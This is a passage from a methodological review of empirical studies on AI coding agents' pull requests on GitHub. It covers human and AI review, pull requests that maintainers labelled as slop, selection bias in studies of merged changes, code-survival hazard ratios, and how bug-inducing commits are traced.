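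The same thing may explain why a manual check found human involvement almost entirely in Copilot's and Devin's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 merged agent pull requests had no visible feedback or commits from a reviewer. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits. Copilot and Devin accounted for 54 of those 56 cases. Codex accounted for one, although 167 of the 364 pull requests were Codex's.

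Studies also define human involvement differently. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) counts only comments that address @copilot, because it studies what triggers the agent. It leaves out discussion between people, which is most relevant to independent review.

### When AI does the reviewing

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found an AI review on 248,641 of 2,830,284 agent pull requests (8.8%). The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 of them, as when Copilot reviews a pull request that Copilot wrote. A different product reviewed the change in 45,269, and 4,773 had both kinds of review. The number of pull requests reviewed by a different product rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. The study didn't collect human reviews, so people may have read these changes too.

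AI tools commented on about 35% of the agent pull requests in the popular repositories that Duma and colleagues studied. Popular projects may use more AI reviewers, but the 35% figure also appears to include an agent's replies on its own pull request.

An AI review can also look like a human one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that 220 of 283 agent pull requests in the crewAI repository carry a comment from a maintainer's account that begins "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". On 162 of them, it is the only comment by anyone other than the author. In one case, it appeared two minutes after the pull request opened, no approval followed, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later for inactivity. A researcher who relied on account types would record a prompt review by a maintainer. This comment is labeled as AI-written, but a maintainer who pastes in a chatbot's review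 may not label it.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that 45.2% of 281 pull requests reviewed only by AI tools were merged, compared with 68.4% of 1,176 reviewed only by people, and takes the difference as a sign that human involvement improves outcomes. But the difference could easily arise because people choose to review pull requests that are already more likely to be merged. The AI tools comment automatically and don't decide what to merge, so a pull request that nobody wants would get an AI comment and then no further attention. About 20% of the pull requests with only AI review had stalled.

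*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that the association between Copilot review and merging depends on whether a human or a bot wrote the pull request. At any given time, human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were 4.2% more likely to be merged than pull requests it hadn't reviewed, while bot pull requests that it had reviewed were 21.5% less likely.

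### Why a pull request may have few comments

A pull request may have no comments because the change was too simple to need discussion. A maintainer can fully review a spelling correction in seconds and merge it. Comparing changes of similar size and type helps account for this, although a one-line change can still be hard to check.

Someone may also have reviewed the code before it reached GitHub. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers plan before implementing and validate all of an agent's output. These developers are professionals who care about quality, and other users may be less careful. SWE-chat's session logs also show developers correcting agents far more often than the commits suggest. Codex's median of about one minute is too short for anyone to have read a substantial change after the pull request opened, so either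 its users had usually read the code beforehand or nobody read it before the merge.

The GitHub record is the same in all of these cases. Session logs would help only where a developer had objected to the code, so researchers may also have to ask the developers.

More comments don't necessarily mean better review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. The AI-generated code may have needed more correction, or reviewers may have trusted it less. Another round also takes the author very little effort when an agent makes the changes.

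### Reviews became shorter in projects without agents too

A project's reviews may become quicker and less thorough after it adopts agents, but the same might have happened without them. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tested this by measuring 11 aspects of the work of 669 developers in 103 repositories from AIDev, before and after they adopted agents. It compared the changes with those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

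This comparison is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before).

Suppose comments per review fell from 4.0 to 3.0 among adopters and from 4.0 to 3.1 among non-adopters. The estimated effect of agents is (3.0 − 4.0) − (3.1 − 4.0) = −0.1, because comments also fell by 0.9 among non-adopters. Looking only at adopters would attribute the full drop of 1.0 to agents.

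Awan found this kind of pattern in real data. After adoption, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed similarly in the repositories without agents. Adoption was associated with much longer pull request descriptions (76.8% longer) and somewhat better testing. Agents often write the descriptions, so the extra length doesn't show that developers spent more time explaining their work.

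Figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) are consistent with this. For changes with no detected AI use, reviewers left 62% as many comments per thousand lines in December 2025 as in early 2024. For AI changes, the December rate was 41% of that same early 2024 level. Most merged changes without detected AI still had a review (81.7% in December), so reviewers were mainly writing fewer comments per line. They may have read less carefully, or changes may have become longer while each received about the same number of comments.

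These results are good evidence that a project's own use of agents didn't cause its shorter reviews, but they don't rule out a wider effect of AI. Developers in the comparison repositories may have used AI tools that left no trace, or asked a chatbot to check code instead of discussing it. If AI changed reviewing everywhere at once, subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove that effect too.

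### The pull requests that maintainers call slop

Data on merged changes leaves out the work that maintainers turn away. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. Removing 173 false matches by hand left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. Almost all were from late 2025 or 2026, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

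Maintainers and bots usually closed them, with a median time of about six and a half hours. Only 11 (0.6%) were merged. Maintainers often apply the label at the moment they reject something, so this merge rate doesn't apply to poor AI code in general. The 11 exceptions are still interesting because a project accepted each one even though someone there had called it slop.

Two-thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue, so many contributors had at least started from a reported problem. But contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. A study that searches for agent traces would probably count many of the rest as human work. If maintainers were right that these involved AI, undisclosed AI work makes the human merge rate look lower than it is.

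Raskin and colleagues also recorded the reasons maintainers gave. The table lists the most common ones, and a pull request can have several.

| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Added nothing useful | 92 | 73 |
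| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Suspicious author profile | 82 | 68 |

The paper counts 439 of 1,779 pull requests, about a quarter, as closed or marked without a reason, although it also says that most were. More than three-quarters of the 439 came from two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python package Click, which together supplied 42% of the sample. In the other projects, maintainers gave no reason for about 10% of pull requests. Maintainers may have stayed silent because they were exhausted, had a policy of not arguing with spammers, or had discussed the pull request in a private channel.

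"Looked AI-generated" is a judgement about where the code came from, not about what was wrong with it. Some of these contributors may have been inexperienced people who used no AI. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which suggests false accusations were fairly rare, although a wrongly accused newcomer might leave without protesting.

The count of 76 repositories is a minimum, because the search misses every project that closes bad pull requests without using one of these words. The increase in 2026 is also partly uncertain, since maintainers may have started using "slop" for contributions they would previously have just closed. Seven of the pull requests also disappeared from GitHub between the search and the manual reading.

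### What a study of merged changes leaves out

Many studies of agents' code examine only merged changes, because that is the code projects use. Merged changes are a sensible sample for studying what ended up in a project, but a poor one for judging how well agents write code, since maintainers have already rejected much of the work they didn't like.

Suppose that agents and people each open 100 pull requests, and that 40 of the agents' requests and 20 of the people's are faulty. Maintainers are suspicious of agents and check their work closely, so they merge 4 of the 40 faulty agent requests and 48 of the 60 sound ones. They trust their colleagues more, and merge 10 of the 20 faulty human requests and 76 of the 80 sound ones.

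| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty share of everything opened | 40% | 20% |
| Faulty share of merged changes | 4 of 52 (7.7%) | 10 of 86 (11.6%) |

If maintainers check agents' changes more closely than people's, a study of merged code could find fewer faults in the agents' work even if agents submitted twice as many faulty changes. Checking agents less closely would make their work look worse than it is compared with people's. A difference in faults found after merging can therefore come from the review as well as from the code.

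Merge times have the same problem. Among merged performance changes, agents' pull requests took a median of 4.99 hours and people's took 19.16 hours. But projects did not merge 45.6% of the agents' pull requests and 26.7% of the people's. If maintainers quickly abandoned difficult agent changes but worked through difficult human ones, the merged agent changes would be the easy ones, which would make their merge times shorter.

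A study that includes only approved changes can miss a large gap between the merge rates of agents and people. *Merged, Not Measured* compares 358 closed performance fixes from repositories with fixes by both groups. Projects merged 40% of the agents' fixes and 79% of the people's. Someone other than the author had approved 24% of the agents' fixes and 41% of the people's. Among those approved fixes, projects merged 95% of the agents' and 94% of the people's.

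Researchers can avoid much of this by following every pull request from the day it opens and reporting how many were merged, closed, left open or deleted. This method still misses the attempts developers discarded in private, which differ between agents as much as drafts do.

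## Does agent-written code last as long as human code after merging?

Copilot's code seems to stay unmodified longer than human code, at least in changes that projects merged before August 2025. For other agents, the evidence is too thin or depends too much on the method to support a conclusion. Different studies have found that agent code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or less long. Some of this disagreement comes from how studies measure survival, because defensible analyses of the same Devin-written lines can support any of the three answers.

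### Following a line through later commits

To measure code survival, researchers take each line that a merged pull request added and look for the first later commit that changes or deletes it. Git stores snapshots of files rather than a history of each line, so researchers have to reconstruct that history.

Suppose Ana's leap-year fix put a condition on line 40 of a file. A week later, Ben adds ten lines at the top, which moves the condition to line 50. A program that keeps checking line 40 finds different text there and wrongly records that the condition was modified. Researchers can avoid this by tracking the line with Git's "blame" command, which traces where each line came from. In reverse mode, it starts at the merge and reports the last commit in which each line existed, so the next commit is the one that changed it.

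Rahman and colleagues (November 2026) tracked about 276,000 lines both by line number and by identity. Line-number tracking reported changes to 64.5% of the human lines, while identity tracking reported changes to 29.0%. One team member then checked 299 lines by reading the later changes to their files. Identity tracking was right 98.7% of the time when it reported a modification, compared with 35.9% for line-number tracking. Many of the false reports came from files that had been renamed or moved. Identity tracking missed about 7% of the real modifications, often because an identical line existed elsewhere in the file. The check covered only files with fairly short histories, so both methods may do worse on files that change often.

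### Lines that nobody has changed yet

Most lines are still unmodified when a study stops collecting data. Statisticians call these lines censored. If a project merged one in July and the data end in December, researchers know only that it lasted at least five months.

Dropping the censored lines, which were still unchanged when observation ended, would leave only lines that changed and make all code look short-lived. Treating them as permanent would make recent code look more durable, because developers have had less time to change it. This would usually favour agents, whose code tends to be newer.

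The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses each line for as long as researchers can observe it. It estimates *S*(*t*), the share of lines that last beyond *t* days after the merge:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) over every day *i* up to *t*

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of lines that change on day *i*, and *n*ᵢ is the number still unmodified and under observation just before.

Suppose researchers follow ten lines of code, each from the day it was merged. Two change on day 20, so the estimated share surviving is 80%. On day 50, the data run out for four of the other eight. On day 80, one of the remaining four changes, and the estimate falls to 0.80 × 3/4, or 60%. Dropping the four lines whose data ran out would have given 50%, and assuming they never changed would have given 70%.

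Plotting *S*(*t*) gives a survival curve. Rahman and colleagues found that 90.4% of human lines were unmodified after 30 days, compared with 88.2% of Devin's lines and 88.8% of lines from the other four agents, which they call human-supervised. The curves crossed about 45 to 60 days after the merge, and for most of the following months a larger share of agent lines than human lines remained unmodified.

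### What a hazard ratio means

Researchers usually summarise the difference between two survival curves with a hazard ratio (HR). The hazard is the chance that a line changes on a given day if it has lasted until then. If 10 of every 1,000 remaining human lines change on a given day, an HR of 0.8 means that 8 of every 1,000 remaining agent lines do, and an HR of 1.5 means that 15 do. When the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

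Most of these studies estimate the ratio with a Cox model, which assumes that

hazard for agent lines on day *t* = HR × hazard for human lines on day *t*.

The model allows the human hazard to rise and fall but assumes that the ratio stays the same, which it often doesn't. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier study of the same pull requests by the same team, reports an overall HR of 0.83, but the ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. Over the first 90 days, agent lines stayed unmodified for only 0.8 days longer on average, which was not a significant difference, so an HR of 0.83 doesn't mean that agent code lasts 17% longer.

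### Modified code isn't necessarily bad code

A developer may change a line to fix a mistake or to expand a feature that users liked. Only about a quarter of the later commits fixed defects, and Rahman and colleagues found that 18.8% of the edits to a line's content changed only its spacing.

Edits to Devin's code were also more often superficial. Of the modifications the team could classify, 14.2% of those to Devin's lines changed only names, values or formatting, compared with 5.8% of those to human lines. When the team counted only edits that changed the structure of the surrounding code, such as adding a condition, some differences changed in size but none reversed direction.

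Long survival doesn't prove that code is good, either, because survival measures only how soon people or agents change the code. A faulty function can remain untouched for years because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

### Four studies that disagree

Studies disagree on whether agent-written code lasts as long as human code after merging. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) finds that human code survives longer than code from any of five agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) finds no significant overall difference. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) finds that the result depends on the agent, and *Will It Survive?* finds that agent code lasts longer.

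| Study | What it measures | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Commits that keep all their added lines | 3 days to 3 weeks | Higher share for people than for every agent |
| Xia and Miller | Time until a line changes | Up to 13 months | HR 1.11 (0.85–1.45) |
| Kraishan | Later commits to the main file, per changed line | 90 days | Lowest for Claude Code; Codex and Devin at the human level |
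| Rahman and colleagues, earlier study | Time until a line changes | At least 5 months | HR 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

The results for Claude Code depend heavily on the measure. Popescu and colleagues found especially heavy churn, or reworking, after its commits, while Kraishan found less churn after its pull requests than in any other group. Claude Code's pull requests are unusually large, and the two studies handle size very differently.

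Popescu and colleagues count a commit as surviving only if every added line survives, which is less likely for a large commit. In their sample, the median pull request changed 376 lines when Claude Code wrote it and about 60 when a person did. If each line had a 0.5% chance of changing, independently of the others, a commit that added 60 lines would survive 74% of the time, and one that added 376 lines would survive only 15% of the time.

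Kraishan divides the number of later commits by the size of the pull request, which lowers the rate for large ones. If the main file of every pull request received three later commits, the rate would be 5.8 per 100 changed lines for the median human pull request (52 lines) and 0.6 for the median Claude Code one (495 lines). The medians in the study were 5.3 and 0.5, so size alone could explain nearly the whole gap. Without the division, Claude Code's count was only negligibly lower than the human count. The count can also include commits that don't touch the lines the pull request added.

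Kraishan also reports reverts, which are commits that undo earlier work. The rates were 6.1% for Codex's pull requests, 11.5% for people's and 14.5% for Devin's. Kraishan identified reverts by searching for revert-style messages on later commits to the same file, but doesn't describe checking what those commits undid, so some may have reversed an unrelated change.

Pull request size can't fully explain Popescu and colleagues' results, because Codex's pull requests were about as large as people's and its code still survived less often. The differences were small, though. If one agent commit and one human commit are picked at random, the human commit has the better survival rate only 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit does. The study also appears to measure survival from the commit rather than the merge. If so, changes made during review would count as failures to survive,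 which would lower the measured survival rate of an agent like Copilot that revises its work in public.

By the end of Xia and Miller's study, 75.8% of agent lines were still unmodified, compared with 65.6% of human lines, yet the hazard ratio was slightly above 1. The agent lines were newer on average, so developers had less time to change them before the study ended. The Cox model accounts for this censoring and compares lines only within the same repository.

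### 88 analyses of the same code

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from measurement, Rahman and colleagues went back to the 854,139 lines of code from their earlier study, which 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories in the AIDev dataset. They followed the lines until 31 December 2025.

They varied nine choices. Three concern the data: how to follow a line, which files to keep, and what to count and how to weight it. Two concern the changes: what qualifies as a modification and how to classify its purpose. The other four are whether to compare code across or within repositories, how to calculate uncertainty, how long to follow the code, and how to identify who changed it.

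The team ran 88 analyses, 44 for the supervised agents and 44 for Devin, each using a different combination of the choices that determine the hazard ratio. Half of each set compares agent code with human code from all the repositories, and half only with human code from the same repository. The team then recalculated the uncertainty in three ways and repeated the analyses with different observation periods.

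The choice of which files to count can greatly change the result. Some projects store copies of other people's libraries, or files that a program generates, and replace them in bulk. The dataset contains 205,180 lines from such files, 96% of them in human pull requests and most of those in a single file. With these lines included, later commits changed 46.5% of human lines, and the supervised agents' HR across repositories was 0.38. Without them and a few thousand similar lines, the human share fell to 25.0% and the HR rose to 0.89. Keeping these files would make agent code look much more durable than human code simply because some projects had replaced them in bulk.

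### One pull request with 41.7% of Devin's lines

Devin's pull request #1059 in pdfme, a library for creating PDFs, added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study. Later commits changed only 4.8% of those lines, compared with 21.5% of Devin's lines overall, so the figure for lines outside this pull request must be about 33%. The result for Devin therefore depends on how much weight this pull request gets.

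The pdfme pull request contains more than two-fifths of the lines in the Devin data, although it is only one of 412 pull requests. To count every pull request equally, the researchers weighted each line by 1 divided by the number of lines in its pull request. They also counted hunks, which are blocks of consecutive added lines, and treated a hunk as modified as soon as any of its lines changed.

| What counts equally | Devin's HR across repositories | 95% confidence interval |
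|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Each pull request | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of lines | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |

Each of these ways of counting is valid. Counting lines describes all the code that Devin added to these projects, counting pull requests describes a typical contribution, and counting blocks gives more weight to Devin's many small edits. A study that reported only one of these figures could suggest either that Devin's code lasts slightly longer than human code or that developers change it much sooner, depending on which one it chose.

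*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) follows whole files, the coarsest unit, using 508 created by agents and 508 created by humans. Files are less useful than smaller units for measuring survival because most of them change. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found later commits to 84.2% of the files in agent pull requests and 88.2% of those in human ones.

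Sampling to save computing time can also change the result. Devin's hazard ratio per line rose from 0.90 to 1.29 when the analysis was limited to 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file, which cuts the largest pull requests most.

The observation period can have a similar effect. Because the data end on a fixed date, requiring at least eight months of follow-up excludes every pull request merged after April 2025. This removed 142 of Devin's pull requests, including the pdfme one, and 61.7% of Devin's lines. The HR rose to 1.70. When the researchers followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, the HR was 1.72, so the increase came from the change in the sample rather than the longer follow-up.

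Choosing a period after looking at the results is even riskier. In the first week after merging, developers seemed to change Devin's code much sooner than human code in the same repositories (HR 1.72, p = 0.007). The researchers split the repositories into two random halves, chose an early period using one half and tested it on the other. They did this five times, and the effect never reappeared.

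### Which human code is the comparison?

Code changes much faster in some projects than in others, so a difference between projects can look like a difference between authors in a comparison across repositories. Suppose 40% of the lines in project A and 10% of the lines in project B change in a year, no matter who wrote them. If 90% of Devin's lines are in A and 90% of the human lines are in B, then 37% of Devin's lines change, compared with 13% of the human lines.

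This matters for Devin because its code appears in only 31 of the 215 repositories, and those have more contributors than the others (a median of nine against four). Counting every line equally, the researchers obtained three different HRs from the same Devin code:

- Compared with human code from all the repositories, the HR was 0.90.
- Compared with human code from the 31 repositories that contain both, it was 0.62.
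- With each line compared only with lines in its own repository, it was 1.06.

All of Devin's code is in those 31 repositories, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.62 comes entirely from comparing it with a different set of human code. Developers evidently changed human code in those repositories sooner than human code elsewhere, which makes Devin's code look more durable.

The 0.62 hazard ratio still mixes projects, so Devin's stable code in pdfme can be compared with human code in a project that is often rewritten. Giving each repository its own baseline hazard prevents this and produces the hazard ratio of 1.06. None of the three hazard ratios differs significantly from 1.

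### Why thousands of lines can be weak evidence

If a developer runs a formatting tool that changes 500 lines, a survival analysis records 500 modifications. They all come from one decision, so they provide much less evidence than 500 separate decisions would. Lines in the same repository also share maintainers, coding rules and release schedules, which can make their survival times related.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Many basic methods treat every line as independent, which makes the standard error far too small. Clustering by repository corrects this by allowing lines from the same project to change together. The 95% confidence interval is

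exp(ln HR ± 1.96 × standard error).

Devin's hazard ratio per line is 0.90, with a standard error of 0.008 if the lines are treated as independent and 0.38 if they are clustered by repository. Treating the lines as independent gives a confidence interval of 0.88–0.91, which seems to show clearly that Devin's code lasts longer. Clustering widens the interval to 0.43–1.89, which is consistent with a large difference in either direction.

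The next table shows how this affects the 88 analyses. Each cell gives three counts in this order: analyses where agent code lasted longer than human code, where there was no significant difference, and where agent code changed sooner.

| Agent code and comparison | Lines independent | Clustered by pull request | Clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
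| Supervised agents, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

When the analyses treat lines as independent, 15 of the 22 across repositories show that developers change Devin's code sooner than human code. When they cluster by repository, only three show this, and all three count blocks of lines.

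The 88 analyses reuse the same code, so they aren't independent. To see what chance could produce, the researchers shuffled the author labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. Three or more "sooner" results for Devin were common in the shuffled data (p = 0.35). For the supervised agents, the shuffled data rarely had as many "longer" results as the real data, either across or within repositories (p = 0.008 for both). The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the supervised agents' 44 analyses, and the two exceptions relied on the inaccurate line-number tracking.

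Clustering may also affect Xia and Miller's finding that agent code fares very differently from project to project. They estimated a separate hazard ratio for each repository and attributed essentially all the variation to real differences between projects rather than sampling error. They don't describe adjusting these estimates for lines that change together. If they didn't adjust them, they underestimated the sampling error and overstated the real differences.

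Projects seem to vary a great deal, however. In one repository, Rahman and colleagues found that later commits had changed 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of the human ones. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%, although the agents had written only 30 lines there.

Xia and Miller found that agent code tended to do worse in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. But this and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation.

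### What 31 repositories can't show

Comparing code within repositories is fairer, but it leaves fewer projects to analyze. For Devin, the within-repository hazard ratio was 1.06, with a confidence interval of 0.41 to 2.08. This is consistent with developers changing Devin's code at anywhere from less than half to about twice the rate for human code.

Rahman and colleagues also calculated how large a difference the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting. For Devin, the hazard ratio would have to be below 0.32 or above 3.13. Even if developers changed Devin's code twice as fast as human code, the study would probably not detect the difference. None of the 22 analyses within repositories found a significant difference for Devin, but this is not evidence that its code lasts as long as human code.

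Code from supervised agents and humans appears together in 128 repositories, so the comparison can detect hazard ratios below 0.63 or above 1.58 but cannot reliably detect a modest difference. Within repositories, the estimated hazard ratio was 0.81 with every line counted equally, which was not statistically significant. The estimate was 0.77 with every pull request counted equally and 0.72 with only structural changes counted, and both were significant.

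### Why might Copilot's code last longer?

Most of the evidence that supervised agents' code lasts longer comes from Copilot. Within repositories, its hazard ratio was 0.65 (0.46–0.95), so its lines were about a third less likely than human-written lines to change at any given time. Codex's hazard ratio was 0.83, but the interval (0.47–1.22) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The data support very few conclusions about Cursor and Claude Code, which contributed only 44 and 31 pull requests. In the earlier study, which gave every pull request equal weight, Cursor's hazard ratio was 1.81 and Claude Code's was 1.66. In the later study, which gave every line equal weight, they were 0.38 and 0.93.

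Copilot may write code that needs less rework, but developers may give it different tasks. Supervised agents wrote more of their code in new files and test files, where lines tend to last longer. Adjusting for file type and for each file's age and recent activity moved their hazard ratio only from 0.81 to 0.84, so these factors explain little of the difference. The study didn't measure how difficult or important each task was.

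Selection before the merge could matter more. Projects rejected or left unmerged more than half of Copilot's pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories, and those may have included most of the weak ones.

Merge timing is another possible explanation. The median supervised pull request was merged on 18 June 2025, and the median human one on 9 April. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code from the same repository and month, the supervised agents' HR moved to 0.96 (0.74–1.24). Few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month, so this doesn't rule out a real advantage. Devin's HR also varied with merge date, from 0.95 overall to 0.61 among pull requests merged from 16 May onwards.

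### Repeating the published comparisons

Rahman and colleagues also applied approximate versions of the other studies' methods to their own data. Xia and Miller's approach, which pools all the agents and compares lines within repositories, gave a hazard ratio of 0.92 (p = 0.68). Xia and Miller had reported 1.11, and neither result was statistically significant.

With Kraishan's method, Copilot again had less churn than people, but Claude Code no longer had the lowest churn. After the researchers accounted for differences between repositories, no agent differed significantly from people.

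A partial replication of the comparison by Popescu and colleagues measured the survival of individual lines, because its data don't identify the first commit in each pull request. After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines were unmodified, compared with 81.8% for Claude Code and 88.6% for Devin, which matches the original ranking. But the shares for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%) were higher than for people, the opposite of the original result. Within repositories, only Copilot's code differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer.

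The reversal for Codex and Copilot could come from counting lines instead of whole commits, or from differences between the projects studied. Popescu and colleagues included many repositories with no stars, while Rahman and colleagues studied established projects with releases and several contributors. Researchers would need to apply both measures to both sets of projects to separate these explanations.

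## Does agent-written code need more fixes?

The public record doesn't settle whether agent-written code needs more fixes than human code. One study finds that merged agent pull requests are more likely than human ones to need a fix soon after merging. Another finds that agents introduce bugs about as often as people, or slightly less often. Both results depend on how researchers identify fixes, and neither study accounts for the kind of work agents and people do.

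Rahman and colleagues found that only about a quarter of later commits to both agent and human code fix defects, so counting every later change also can't show whether agent code needs more fixes. Researchers have looked for faults more directly in four ways.

| Measure | What researchers count | What they can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up fix | Merged changes that a later change repairs | Faults that nobody has repaired yet |
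| Bug-inducing commit | Commits whose lines a later bug fix changed | Faults that come from missing code or from another file |
| Static-analysis warning | Risky or untidy patterns that a tool finds in the code | Mistakes in the program's logic; some warnings are harmless |
| Security advisory | Published security flaws traced to a commit with an agent's mark | Undiscovered flaws and unmarked AI code |

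### How often does someone repair a merged change?

*Who Finishes the Job?* follows 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. The researchers counted a later pull request as a possible repair if it merged in the same repository within 30 days, had the label "fix" in AIDev and edited at least one of the same files, excluding shared boilerplate such as changelogs.

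Many of these candidates had nothing to do with the earlier change. For example, if Ben edits Ana's date reader a week after her leap-year fix, he may be repairing a bug from 2019. Two annotators therefore read 50 pairs of pull requests to decide whether the later one fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced, and they agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the other 4,716 pairs, and one annotator checked a sample of 100. The model had labeled 60 of the 100 pairs as direct fixes, and the annotator agreed with 54 of those labels (90%), split evenly between agent and human pull requests.

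Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one.

The researchers compared agents with people only over the period that both datasets covered, which left 2,012 agent pull requests and 4,063 human ones. Of these, 74 agent pull requests (3.68%) and 95 human ones (2.34%) had a verified fix, so the comparison is based on only 169 repaired pull requests.

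The study reports the difference as an odds ratio. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds are 0.038 for agents (0.0368 / 0.9632) and 0.024 for people (0.0234 / 0.9766), a ratio of 1.59. When the researchers compared pull requests only within the 218 repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, the ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

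Odds are close to probabilities when an event is rare, but not when it is common. In this study, the ratio of probabilities within repositories was 1.59, close to the odds ratio. If 50% of agent changes and 38% of human changes needed a fix, the odds ratio would still be about 1.6, but agent changes would be only 1.3 times as likely to need one. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common fixes are. The gap in this study was 1.3 percentage points, or about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

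### The search probably missed many human fixes

The researchers looked for possible fixes only in the same two sets of pull requests, not in everything that the projects merged. AIDev's human set seems to be a small sample. This study used 5,044 merged pull requests from it, while Gao and colleagues collected 174,567 human pull requests from AIDev's repositories. AIDev covers agent pull requests much more completely.

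That imbalance could produce a difference by itself, because agents tend to repair agents' changes and people tend to repair people's. Suppose 10 of every 100 merges in each group need a fix, and that agents make half of the fixes to agent code while people make the other half and all of the fixes to human code. If the data include every agent fix but only a fifth of the human ones, researchers will find six repaired agent merges and two repaired human ones. Agent code will appear to need three times as many fixes, although the true rates are equal.

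The study applies the same search rules to both groups, but this doesn't correct for fixes that are missing from the data. Searching all later changes in the same repositories would correct for them.

### Who maintains agent code?

*Who Finishes the Job?* also reports that the same agent opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agent pull requests, while people opened 27.4%. This seems to contradict Rahman and colleagues, who found that people made 87.7% of the commits that later modified agent code (1,816 of 2,070).

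The percentages have different denominators. The 69.6% is a share of verified fixes within 30 days, while the 87.7% is a share of all modifying commits, whatever their purpose, over at least five months. For example, suppose agent-written code receives 100 later changes, 10 of them fixes. If agents make seven of the fixes and five of the other 90 changes, they make 70% of the fixes, but people make 88% of all the changes.

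The time period and the choice between commits and pull requests explain only part of the gap. When Rahman and colleagues counted follow-up pull requests within 30 days, agents still made only 25.5% of those that changed Devin's code and 13.3% of those that changed the other agents' code. The rest of the gap probably comes from counting fixes instead of all changes, and from human fixes missing from AIDev. Its human pull requests stop on 28 June 2025, while its agent pull requests continue through July. For an agent change merged in late June, the search could apparently find July fixes only if an agent had made them.

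Across the studies, when an agent returns to agent-written code, it is usually the agent that wrote it. All 71 follow-up pull requests that agents made to Devin's code within 30 days came from Devin. But a person may have found the fault and asked for the repair, so these figures don't show that agents maintain their code unprompted.

Some of this follow-up work continues an earlier task rather than maintaining finished code. One member of the team read 20 commits in which Devin modified its own code and 20 in which Copilot modified its own. Fourteen of Devin's continued the original task or a series of similar ones, compared with six of Copilot's. An agent that splits a job into several pull requests can therefore seem to repair its work more often than a person who finishes the same job in one.

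### How SZZ traces a bug to a commit

Researchers can also start with a bug fix and work backwards. The usual method is the SZZ algorithm, which takes its name from the initials of its three inventors. Suppose a user reports that Ana's library accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, and Ben corrects the condition responsible. SZZ would trace the bug as follows:

1. Find a bug fix, usually by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" or by following links to bug reports. This finds Ben's commit.
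2. Take the lines that the fix changed or deleted, as they stood just before it. Here that is the faulty condition.
3. Use Git's blame command to find the last commit that changed each of those lines. This leads to the commit that added Ana's leap-year fix, which SZZ labels as bug-inducing.

Researchers then check whether that commit has an agent's trace, but in Ana's case either result could mislead them. If the trailer disappeared when Ben squashed the pull request, they attribute the bug to a human. If it survived, they attribute the bug to the agent, even though the faulty condition may be the one Ana rewrote by hand.

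SZZ also misses some bug-inducing commits. If Ben fixes a bug by adding a missing check, he changes no old line for SZZ to trace. *AgentSZZ* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of existing versions, along with bugs whose cause is in a different file from the fix. Even LLM4SZZ, which uses a language model, found only 55.2% of the known bug-inducing commits in a Linux kernel dataset.

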